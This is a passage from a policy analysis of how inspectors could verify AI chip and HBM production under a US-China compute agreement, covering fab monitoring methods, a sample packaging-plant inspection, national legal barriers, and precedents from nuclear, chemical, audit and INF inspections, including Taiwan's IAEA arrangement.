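The compromise at Resende was workable because inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves. A wafer's weight reveals almost nothing about the circuits on it, so panels around a fab's machines would work only if inspectors could examine some of the finished wafers. Enrichment can also leave particles that inspectors collect and analyse, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Still, inspectors who can reliably check a fab's output may not need to see the machines that made it.

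### Instruments on the line and tips from employees

Baker proposes installing instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supplies to detect a plant that under-reports its output. A power meter would show when an EUV machine was running, but not what it was printing. An instrument that read the machine's own data could identify the product and perhaps the recipe.

If inspectors needed an instrument inside, putting one at a step that every chip must pass through would be better than connecting the whole fab. In packaging, that could be the machine that places HBM beside the logic die. A counter there would record how many stacks the plant used without reading their contents. Inspectors who compared its total with the count at the exit would learn the packaging yield. To prevent this, a computer could make the comparison and show them only whether the numbers were close enough. Harack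 and colleagues suggest a jointly checked data centre for private calculations of this kind, though their subject is the use of AI chips. A fab version could be one computer in a sealed cabinet with no connection to the plant's network.

Employees might notice cheating that the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, because neither needs new technology. It is uncertain how well these methods work, which depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A few people might be enough to divert one pod of wafers, but diverting pods every week would probably involve staff in production, records and shipping.

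A government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that workers with something to report don't have to initiate contact. But inspectors would also learn who worked on which line, and rivals could use that information for recruiting. To limit this, interviewers could choose people by badge number, ask only about unrecorded shipments and keep no names. Even so, a worker at SMIC might reasonably doubt any promise of protection from the Chinese state.

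### Who should inspect

American and Chinese officials would most trust findings from their own governments' inspectors, but hosts would be especially wary of those inspectors because both governments could use a plant's secrets. Chinese nationals entering plants in Taiwan would raise a separate problem.

Scher and colleagues give both countries' inspectors a direct role at AI training sites, where larger training runs need the inspectors' written approval and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. A similar ban would be sensible at fabs, although it couldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

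An international agency would be easier to accept. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate recruit from many countries, and a host can reject individual inspectors. But these inspectors may later return to government jobs at home, and Washington and Beijing would have to place a lot of trust in an agency that reported only its conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem in challenge inspections by letting the country that requested the inspection send an observer if the host agrees.

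Staff from third countries may not be neutral, because many of the people who know chip production best come from countries with a stake in it. The Netherlands, for example, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Counting packages takes less expertise than judging a recipe, so an agency could train engineers from other industries for most of the work. It should avoid borrowing staff from chip companies. At Votkinsk, up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors worked for a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft. A similar arrangement at a fab would be hard to defend if the contractor also sold chips.

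The most relevant example of reciprocal inspection is between Brazil and Argentina. Since the early 1990s, their joint agency, ABACC, has sent Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, alongside the IAEA. The two countries were already improving their relations when they created ABACC, so their experience is weaker evidence of what the United States and China would tolerate.

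A joint arrangement seems best for chips. Agency staff from third countries would do the counting, with an escort from the host country. One American and one Chinese official would choose the dates and samples together from an office elsewhere, and both would receive the same report. Each government could test the agency by deliberately submitting a false declaration for one of its own plants to see whether the inspectors noticed. This would give both governments some control over the inspections without sending either's officials into the other's plants.

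### One visit to a packaging plant

Suppose that the joint office selects a packaging plant where each finished chip contains one logic die and eight HBM stacks. On Monday morning, the agency gives the host 24 hours' notice. The IAEA gave the same notice for certain inspections under its older agreements, while newer ones allow as little as two hours. A day should be short enough, because the plant has already sent the agency its nightly hashes and cannot rewrite the past month's records. A camera records the scrap store during the notice period.

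Inspectors leave their phones at the gate and use equipment that the agency keeps in a sealed cabinet on site. An escort takes them along a fixed route, where staff have covered the machine labels and switched off the screens. Customers appear in the records only as code numbers.

The inspectors spend Tuesday counting the stock of sealed trays and opening a random selection to check that the contents match the labels. They then compare the totals with the plant's records for the previous 30 days.

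| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In the plant at the start | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Received during the month | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Shipped in finished chips | 90,000 | 720,000 |
| Unused or in process at the end | 24,000 | 191,200 |
| Scrapped | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Missing | 0 | 800 |

The 800 missing stacks would be enough for 100 chips. If the agreed margin of error is 0.5% of the HBM received, the plant passes with a shortage of up to 4,000 stacks, so it could hide 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. Honest counting errors should produce surpluses as well as shortages, so the agency would also track the running total. If a plant were 800 stacks short every month, its operator would have to explain the shortage even though the plant passed each inspection.

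On Wednesday the inspectors check the scrap for dummies left in place of diverted chips. If a tenth of the 6,000 failed packages were dummies, X-raying 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The plant then crushes the whole batch while the inspectors watch.

The inspectors also copy the serial numbers of 50 chips that left during the month. Another team will look for those chips at their declared destinations to check whether the shipping records were true. The inspectors give the serial numbers to the agency but not to either government, because the numbers could help identify customers.

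The report leaves the plant on Wednesday evening. It states that the plant shipped 90,000 AI chips, that its stock balanced within the agreed margin, and that the seals were intact. It also lists any place the inspectors asked to see but could not. The scrap and stock figures stay at the plant in a safe that the agency and the host can open only together. The company may mark trade secrets in the draft but cannot change the findings.

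Under the INF Treaty, inspectors made two originals of each report and each party kept one, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The agency and the host could do the same and send identical copies to Washington and Beijing. This would make it harder for either government to misquote the report.

The visit would still reveal some secrets. The inspectors could work out from the 90,000 chips shipped and 6,000 scrapped that the packaging yield was about 94%, and the company would have to trust them to keep that figure to themselves.

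### The least access that could satisfy both sides

Declarations and audits might eventually satisfy Beijing about TSMC, whose suppliers and customers are in several countries and could expose false statements. The same methods probably wouldn't satisfy Washington about SMIC, whose Chinese suppliers and customers all depend on one government. Under reciprocal monitoring, TSMC would then have to accept the more intrusive checks Washington wanted at SMIC.

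The least intrusive method that could satisfy both is probably portal monitoring, starting with packaging and HBM plants. Inspectors could count AI chips and their memory without regular access to recipes or yields. Monitoring HBM would also limit the harm if inspectors missed some logic dies, because most leading AI chips are useless without HBM.

That protection is weaker in China, where companies may still have stockpiles of Samsung's memory. The United States would therefore also want cameras to count the wafers leaving SMIC's logic fabs, and TSMC would have to accept the same cameras at its own fabs. This would be easier to accept if the cameras measured only die spacing, because phone makers' designs would stay private.

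Portal monitoring of a chip plant can't rely entirely on watching from outside, as it did at Votkinsk, because the plant could have a hidden exit as small as a cupboard door. Inspectors would need to compare each building with its plans before monitoring began, then make a managed visit perhaps once a year to look for changes and check the stock. If a plant refused even that visit, others would have to trust its exits without having seen them from the inside.

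Instruments on the machines would add confidence, but TSMC and SMIC would both have strong reasons to refuse them. The parties could leave the instruments out at first. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. If exit counts repeatedly failed to match the records, the parties would have a specific reason to ask for more access and would know better where to put the instruments.

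## Legal authority and consent in the United States, South Korea, Japan and China

Any monitoring, even a counter at a loading dock, needs a legal basis. None of these four countries has a law that would let foreign inspectors into a chip plant against the owner's wishes, and an owner who let them in willingly could still commit an offence by showing them controlled technology. But all four admit international chemical weapons inspectors to commercial factories, so each has at least one legal model to copy.

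### The United States

An American chipmaker can already let inspectors in voluntarily, but nobody can make it do so. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The warrant isn't hard to get, because a judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspectors chose the site under a neutral plan. Closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, are exempt, but the Court had recognised only four by 2015, and chipmaking was not one. A treaty would not remove the need for a warrant, because treaties cannot override the Constitution.

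US export law would complicate inspections by Chinese nationals. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national is a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Letting someone look at equipment counts as a release if it reveals controlled technology. An inspector might therefore not need a licence to walk past covered machines, but would almost certainly need one to read a process recipe. Working for an international agency would not change this, because the rules go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Commerce Department already has a licence exception for the official work of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. It could probably write a similar one for chip inspectors without asking Congress, though the exception would have to cover what the inspectors learned as well as the equipment they carried.

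Most of the rest would need Congress. A president could commit the United States to inspections by treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or by an executive agreement that both houses approve by simple majorities. Congress used the second method to approve the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles. A president could act faster alone, but could not promise companies compensation from the Treasury or authorize judges to issue a new kind of warrant.

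The best model for the missing statute is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Its inspection rules, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, require the government to ask first for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government then applies to a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant must report data under it, and that the inspectorate selected the plant by the agreed procedure. For some kinds of plant, the inspectorate must choose at random, weighting the selection by geography and by what it knows about each site. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

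A challenge inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, needs a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses. The government must show probable cause and describe the place and the things it wants to search. These rules would make it hard to guarantee inspectors a few visits a year to unlisted plants without an accusation. An unlisted plant reports no data, so the government could not get an administrative warrant, and without evidence of a violation it could not get a criminal one either. Congress could close the gap by requiring every plant able to make AI chips or HBM to file a report, even if it makes none. A visit to Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico, for example, could then be routine.

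Congress also added limits that suited the owners of chemical plants but would work less well for chips. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* and neighbouring sections require, among other safeguards, that an FBI agent accompany every international team.

| Limit in the 1998 Act | Likely effect if Congress copied it for chips |
|---|---|
| For most kinds of plant, no warrant for a third routine inspection of the same site in a year | An owner who refused consent could hold inspectors to two visits |
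| For some kinds of plant, no warrant for a routine inspection that would take the national total above 20 a year | Enough for Phoenix and Boise at four visits each, but not for the 48 visits that 12 separate Arizona facilities would need |
| No access to pricing, research, personnel or most sales data, though shipment data stay open | Little harm to the count, and some protection for customers |
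| No inspection of people leaving the plant or of their private cars | Staff could carry HBM out in their pockets |
| No sample may go to a laboratory abroad | Inspectors could X-ray chips on site but not send a suspicious one to a foreign expert |
| The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security | Washington could keep inspectors out of a plant indefinitely |

Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by writing more into the agreement. For example, the exemptions for data and for people leaving the plant apply only where the convention does not require otherwise, so a compute agreement that expressly provided for searches at the gate would override them.

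The president's veto is harder to fix. Arms control specialists warned in the 1990s that other countries would copy the American exemptions, and under reciprocal monitoring China would have good reason to. If it did, Chinese laboratories would analyse any suspicious chip from SMIC, and Xi Jinping could close a fab to inspectors on the same grounds as an American president. Congress would probably insist on the veto anyway. A workable compromise might allow the veto but stop the plant from making AI chips until inspectors return, as the Scher draft would for any plant that goes unmonitored.

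The 1998 Act bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in connection with the convention as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If a law on chip plant inspections had no such clause, Washington could try to make consent to inspections a condition of subsidies, and might rarely need a warrant. Congress would give up that useful tool if it copied the clause without considering how it would affect chip plants.

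### Compensation for stolen secrets

The 1998 Act also deals with the leaks that chipmakers fear. A company that loses secrets through an inspection can claim compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice before suing so that the government can seek redress by diplomacy. It first has to present a plausible case that an inspector took or disclosed its proprietary information without permission. The burden then moves to the government to disprove the claim. The court considers, among other evidence, whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

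These terms are generous to a chipmaker, which would rarely have a witness to the theft. But claims in that court normally lapse after six years, and the leak of Samsung's DRAM recipe took about that long to come to light. Courts allow more time when the owner could not have known of the loss, but a company would be wiser to ask Congress for a longer limit than to rely on that exception.

The amounts could also be very large. Developing Samsung's DRAM recipe cost several times what it would cost to keep resident inspectors at every listed site for a year. The South Korean or Japanese finance ministry might hesitate to offer the same guarantee.

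The US government would try to recover the money. The Act imposes sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped that inspector disclose secrets. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president may waive them and full repayment can end them early. Several of the penalties would have little effect on China, because the United States already refuses to sell it arms and much controlled technology. Others would hurt, such as barring American banks from lending to the Chinese government and barring its state-owned airlines from landing in the United States. Sanctions would also give China an excuse to stop cooperating, so a president would probably hesitate to use them over one leaked yield figure.

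If the Act is a guide, all this could take years. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. Congress passed the Act in October 1998, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. A similar delay would leave American plants uninspected while China was supposed to be opening its own, so the parties should probably pass their domestic laws before the agreement takes effect.

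### South Korea

South Korea has the strictest protection for the technology that inspectors would be near. Its main law on industrial technology, passed in 2006, lets the government designate "national core technologies" whose loss could harm national security or the economy. The list includes the design and manufacture of DRAM at 30 nm or below and the stacking of memory dies, so it covers HBM. If the state helped pay for a core technology's development, a company needs the industry ministry's approval to transfer it abroad. Otherwise, the company has to notify the ministry, which can stop the transfer. A 2022 law on strategic industries requires approval in more cases.

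The penalties have become harsher. Since July 2025, anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (over $4 million). Prosecutors once had to prove that the leaker intended the technology to be used abroad, but now they need only prove that the leaker knew it would be. A Samsung manager who gave a foreign inspector process data without the ministry's approval would risk these penalties, whatever the manager's motives.

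The scope of "core technology" is also unclear. In 2018 Samsung fought the release of workplace reports on chemical exposure, which former chip workers wanted as evidence in claims over serious illnesses. An expert committee of the industry ministry found that parts of the reports contained national core technology. In 2019 the National Assembly tightened the law to restrict what public bodies may release about such technologies. Officials could surely reach the same finding about a floor plan or a scrap record.

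An agreement approved by the National Assembly could solve most of this. The constitution requires the Assembly's consent for treaties that restrict sovereignty or deal with matters normally settled by legislation, and a treaty on fab inspections seems to do both. Consent takes a simple majority, and an approved treaty has the same force as an ordinary law. It would be safer to also amend the technology law to list what staff may show inspectors, so that plant managers don't have to work out which of the two laws prevails.

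Winning the vote would be much harder than the drafting. South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States, an ally, was ratified more than four years after it was signed, and an opposition lawmaker set off tear gas in the chamber on the day of the vote in 2011. A vote on admitting inspectors acting on China's behalf would come after years of prosecutions over CXMT. Supporters could make their case much more easily if the inspectors came from third countries and the text barred them from seeing recipes.

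### Japan

Japan may need the least new legislation. Its listed plant is Micron's in Hiroshima, and the main obstacle to inspecting it is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The act requires the trade ministry's permission to provide controlled technology to people who live abroad and, since 2022, to some residents under a foreign government's influence. The ministry could grant that permission for a defined set of inspections.

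Trade secret law is less of an obstacle. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act punishes theft with up to ten years in prison, but does not stop Micron from sharing its own secrets. It could apply if Micron showed inspectors confidential information belonging to an equipment supplier or a customer. A 2022 economic security law allows subsidies for important supply chains, including chips, and lets the government attach conditions against technology leaks. A 2024 law set up security clearances for sensitive economic information held by the government. Neither law prohibits counting HBM stacks, but if a subsidy condition did, officials would have to rewrite it.

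Micron is an American company, which affects inspections of its fab in Hiroshima. If a Chinese inspector there saw technology subject to US export controls, US rules would treat this as a re-export to China, so the inspection would need permission from the US government as well as Japan's. The same rules could apply in South Korea or Taiwan to technology that came with American machines.

Japan could model the right of entry on its own chemical weapons law, which the Diet passed in 1995, within weeks of the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. That law allows international inspectors to enter plants with Japanese officials, examine records and take samples, and it punishes owners who refuse. The inspectors do not need a warrant. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1972 that the constitution's warrant rule does not automatically apply to administrative inspections, such as tax checks, that do not aim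 to collect evidence of a crime.

The Diet would have to approve the compute agreement too. If the upper house rejected it or failed to act within 30 days, the lower house's decision would stand. A Japanese government with a solid majority in the lower house could therefore ratify the agreement more easily than an American president, who needs the votes of 67 senators.

### China

Chinese law gives officials several overlapping reasons to stop an inspection. The authorities could classify SMIC's output as secret under the state secrets law, which China revised in 2024. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It also restricts exports of "important data", a category that regulators define. Since July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related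 to national security and interests", even when they are not formally secret.

These laws affect ordinary business research. In 2023 the police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees, who remained in custody until 2025. The authorities also fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting statistical surveys for foreign clients without approval. Collecting figures on a factory's monthly output for a foreign body would closely resemble the work Mintz was fined for.

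The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, can ratify an agreement that conflicts with existing law, and the government can then issue rules to carry it out, as it did for chemical inspections in 1995. Once the leadership has decided, no Chinese court or opposition party is likely to block the agreement, but no independent court could make the security services respect it if the leadership changed its mind.

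Inspectors would therefore want more than a general promise of access. The agreement could list the records that inspectors may see, declare in advance that those records are not state secrets, and give inspectors immunity for official acts. Staff at SMIC would also need protection, since a Chinese manager who handed over a shipping record could otherwise be punished under the Counter-Espionage Law after the inspectors left. It is unclear whether anyone at SMIC would trust that protection.

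### How American audit inspectors got access in 2022

The best evidence that Beijing can set such laws aside comes from audit inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade China blocked it from inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, saying that audit papers might contain state secrets and that foreign regulators could not operate freely on its territory. A limited enforcement agreement in 2013 did not lead to regular inspections.

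Congress changed the incentives in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping its requirement that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections, and in August the two sides signed an agreement.

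Under the agreement, the PCAOB alone chose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete audit papers, though they could view but not copy some items, such as personal data. They could also interview the auditors directly. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB declared that, for the first time, it had full access. The following May, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

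The threat of delisting seems to have been decisive, because Beijing agreed only after the law had set a deadline. But China also limited what the inspectors could see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers were probably among the most sensitive, and leaving put them beyond the PCAOB's reach. A government facing fab inspections could similarly move its most sensitive production out of the plants listed for inspection before the inspectors arrived, which is another reason to list plants by what they can make.

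China's securities regulator also presented the deal as reciprocal, listing reciprocity first among the agreement's features and saying that each side could inspect relevant accounting firms in the other's territory. In practice the Americans did the inspecting, because the dispute was over American inspections. This is some evidence that Beijing may accept very unequal inspections if its formal rights are equal and it has a lot to lose by refusing.

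Access has lasted beyond the first year, and the PCAOB inspected firms again in 2023 and 2024. In November 2023 it announced fines totalling $7.9 million against three firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2025 the greater threat to the arrangement came from Washington. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to another regulator, but the Senate dropped that provision.

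The comparison with fabs is limited because an online retailer's audit file is much less sensitive than SMIC's production records. Washington would also struggle to find a threat as strong as delisting was in 2022, since SMIC left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 and is already under American export controls. It might have to offer to relax those controls instead.

### American end-use checks in China

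American officials also enter Chinese companies to see whether controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks are based on a 2004 understanding between the two governments. An American export control officer asks for a visit, and China's commerce ministry arranges it and sends someone along. The ministry can therefore block a check by not arranging it, and for about two years around the pandemic few checks took place.

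In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, the department could put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from those goods almost completely. China's commerce ministry soon began arranging visits again, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after successful checks.

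As with the audits, Beijing cooperated when refusal meant preset, escalating penalties for Chinese companies, and it received something in return. End-use checks resemble fab inspections more than audits do, because officials visit industrial sites and look at equipment. But the checks are limited to a narrow question about goods that the United States sold. An officer can confirm that a machine is still in its declared building without learning how many chips it makes.

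Neither arrangement involves Chinese officials entering American plants, which shows that Beijing will sometimes let Americans in without equal access in practice. This weakens the prediction that it would insist on entering TSMC or Samsung fabs. But they are weaker evidence about a compute agreement, because the Chinese companies wanted something that only the United States could provide. A limit on AI chips would restrain Chinese companies whether or not they bought anything American.

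### How the INF Treaty bound American allies

A deal between the United States and China would not by itself oblige South Korea or Japan to admit inspectors. The INF Treaty raised the same problem in 1987, because Soviet inspectors would need to enter five countries that were not parties to it. The United States had placed missiles covered by the treaty in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and was preparing a base for more in the Netherlands.

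The governments solved this with three sets of documents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. Three days later, in Brussels, the United States and the five hosts signed an agreement in which the hosts consented to Soviet inspections on their territory. Each host also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union, so that it gave its consent directly to the country sending the inspectors. The Soviet Union made a similar agreement with Czechoslovakia and East Germany, where it had missiles. Soviet inspectors began visiting bases in Western Europe in 1988, with American escorts.

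A compute agreement could follow the same pattern. South Korea and Japan would each sign an agreement with the United States and exchange diplomatic notes with China, perhaps naming an international agency to carry out inspections in place of Chinese inspectors. Taiwan could not simply do the same, since neither the United States nor China recognises it as a state.

But the European hosts had an easier decision than South Korea would. The missiles belonged to the American military, which could open its own bases and escort the inspectors. Samsung and SK Hynix are private Korean companies, so the American military has no authority to let inspectors into their fabs. The treaty also removed the American missiles, which hundreds of thousands of Europeans had marched against, and the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. Korean voters would be asked to accept foreign inspectors in the country's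 most valuable factories, and possibly a limit on what those factories could sell.

### Why Seoul and Tokyo might agree

The limit on sales may matter more to Seoul than the inspections. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and the Scher draft's Executive Council could cap the world's output of AI chips, and so cut Korean memory sales, without a Korean vote. Seoul would have good reason to demand a seat on the Council, or at least a veto over rules for its own plants. It would have leverage because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and a count that left them out would be close to useless.

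An agreement could also restore some of the HBM sales to China that American controls have ended, as the Scher draft's presumption in favour of AI chip sales between parties might do. Washington could replace the annual licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China with ones lasting several years. SK Hynix still wants to expand at Dalian, so a longer licence could be worth more to it than the cost of a camera at the loading dock.

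Japan has less to gain directly. Micron, an American company, would receive most of the benefit from any new HBM sales. Japanese toolmakers might even lose, since Tokyo Electron has recently earned about 40% of its revenue in China and an agreement that slowed new Chinese fabs would reduce those sales. Japan's best reason to agree would be security, because inspections would give it figures it cannot now get on Chinese AI chips.

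South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea and roughly 55,000 in Japan, so both governments would find it hard to refuse a serious American request. China can also apply pressure. It punished South Korean businesses after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, and in November 2025 it halted imports of Japanese seafood during a dispute over Taiwan. If Washington and Beijing both wanted the inspections, both could press Seoul and Tokyo to agree. Seoul and Tokyo would be in a much worse position if the United States and China later fell out and each demanded that they stop cooperating with the other.

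South Korea and Japan's most recent commitment on the subject suggests that they do not favor inspections. On 15 November 2026, they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea were among the first seven countries to sign the initiative's founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

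The San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to protect "sensitive technologies", which include manufacturing capabilities, components and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. According to the Times of Oman, the declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that guard these technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control". The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses nearly the same phrase. The signatories plainly had technologies like HBM production in mind.

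The word "undue" leaves room for some access. Access that a national parliament had approved, with limits on what inspectors could see, would arguably not be undue. The declaration also covers theft, illicit transfers and acquisition by hostile actors, and a sealed counter that reported one number a month would involve none of these. Inspections that revealed process recipes would be much harder to defend. The declaration therefore seems compatible with portal monitoring, but probably not with giving Chinese officials free access to a plant in Icheon.

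The politics around the declaration are less flexible than its wording. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as drawn up with China in mind and as a message to Beijing before that week's summit in Shenzhen. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported on a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If Washington kept to that position, Seoul and Tokyo could hardly accept inspectors from a body set up by Beijing. They could join one that the United States had helped create, but would want Washington to confirm this in writing.

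The declaration could also help the allies negotiate as a group. It proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week, according to *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). The members could use a working group to settle which data their companies would show and who would pay for leaks before anyone talked to Beijing. That would stop Washington from promising China access to Korean plants on terms Seoul had not seen. It would not settle the terms for Taiwan, which did not sign the declaration.

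## Bringing Taiwan's fabs into the agreement

Five of the 12 likely sites outside China are in Taiwan, which could not exchange diplomatic notes with Beijing as South Korea or Japan could. Taiwan has its own elected government, courts, army and customs service, but Beijing claims it as a province and only about a dozen states have diplomatic relations with it. Inspectors need permission to enter a fab in Tainan, and Beijing and Taipei disagree about who has the right to give it.

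### What each government could not sign

Beijing bases its position partly on Resolution 2758, in which the UN General Assembly (1971) recognised its representatives as "the only lawful representatives of China to the United Nations". Beijing holds that the resolution also settled that Taiwan belongs to China. The resolution does not mention Taiwan, and Taipei and Washington argue that it settled only who represents China at the UN. Whichever reading is correct, Beijing could not sign an agreement that listed Taiwan as a state or had Taipei sign as an equal party. It would also object to any document bearing Taiwan's official name, the Republic of China.

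Taipei could not sign a text that described TSMC's plants in Taiwan as being in the People's Republic or made inspections there depend on Beijing's permission. President Lai Ching-te maintains that neither Taipei nor Beijing is subordinate to the other. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, is friendlier to Beijing and more relaxed about what Taiwan is called, but it has never proposed letting Beijing decide who enters a Taiwanese factory.

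Washington has recognised Beijing as the sole legal government of China since 1979. It "acknowledges" but does not endorse the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, so it could not sign a text that treated Taiwan as a state or accepted Beijing's claim. In 1982 it also agreed to "six assurances" that Taiwan had proposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, these include promises not to get involved in deciding Taiwan's sovereignty and not to mediate between Taiwan and China. The promise not to mediate complicates a compute agreement, because an American official who carried Beijing's inspection demands to Taipei and came back with terms would be very close to mediating. Washington would presumably answer that it was negotiating its own agreement with Taipei. A president could take that view because the assurances are policy rather than law, but many in Congress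 would object.

These limits leave some room for an agreement, because each of the three governments needs only to avoid signing a statement it rejects. It doesn't need the others to accept its position on sovereignty.

### Why an inspection implies a claim

Normally the government in charge of a territory invites inspectors, gives them visas and immunity, and can reject individual inspectors. Taipei would be acting as any state would if it did these things, while Beijing would be exercising an authority over Taiwan that the People's Republic has never had. The same dispute over Taiwan's status could arise from the heading under which an annex lists a plant.

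Beijing might classify the Taiwanese plants as domestic, which would fit its claim to Taiwan but have inconvenient consequences. Moving the five Taiwanese sites to the Chinese side of the list would raise China's total from 6 to 11 and cut the rest of the world's from 12 to 7. At four visits per site each year, China would have to accept 44 visits instead of 24. It would be responsible for the output of fabs it does not control, and any limit on Chinese production would have to cover the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. Beijing would also be unable to arrange a visit to Tainan if American negotiators asked for one.

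Beijing therefore has a practical reason to keep these plants off its own list, even though it insists they are in China. The IAEA has handled Taiwan's nuclear sites in roughly this way for more than fifty years.

### How the IAEA inspects Taiwan

The United States began supplying Taiwan with civilian nuclear technology under a 1955 agreement, which let American officials check how Taiwan used it. A three-way agreement in 1964 handed the checks to the IAEA. Its replacement, INFCIRC/158, took effect on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. On 9 December the IAEA's Board of Governors recognised Beijing as the only government with the right to represent China.

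The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the terms. Washington and Taipei jointly tell the agency about nuclear material and equipment that goes from the United States to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The agency has 30 days to add the items to an inventory or explain that it cannot check them. Taipei promises not to use anything in the inventory for a military purpose, and the agency's inspectors check that it complies. The inventory also includes any plutonium that a listed reactor produces.

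While an item is on the list, the United States suspends its right to inspect it. If the IAEA becomes unable to inspect the item, the item automatically comes off the list and the United States regains that right. The agency may then share what it knows with American officials so that they can take over. Any of the three parties can end the agreement with six months' notice, but the checks continue on plutonium that Taiwan has already produced.

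INFCIRC/158 is even reciprocal on paper. The United States makes a matching promise for material that moves there from Taiwan. The IAEA keeps a second list for this material and sends both lists to both governments every year.

The arrangement survived the break with Taipei partly because IAEA officials kept it quiet. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported in March that the agency's staff had delayed publishing the text until after a Board meeting, to avoid a debate on whether to continue. The IAEA's lawyers considered the agreements valid unless the Board decided otherwise. Inspectors went to Taiwan that October. In November, a Chinese diplomat told the Romanians that Beijing had rejected any further contact between the IAEA and Taiwan, including inspections (Aninoiu, 1972, *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*).

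Romania had proposed the Board's resolution recognising Beijing, so it was well placed to object. In another telegram that November, the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) called the inspection a violation of the resolution. But it advised against raising the matter at the Board, because Beijing had not asked Romania to and did not seem interested in the IAEA at the time.

American officials expected the inspections to end once China joined. Charles Van Doren, a lawyer at the US arms control agency, wrote a secret memorandum on Taiwan's plans for a plant to extract plutonium, *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant* (1972). He judged that Beijing would insist on stopping the inspections if it became a member, and that the United States would then have to rely on its own inspection rights. He was more worried about a Canadian-built research reactor, because Canada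 had no inspection rights of its own and could hardly negotiate them now that it no longer recognised Taipei.

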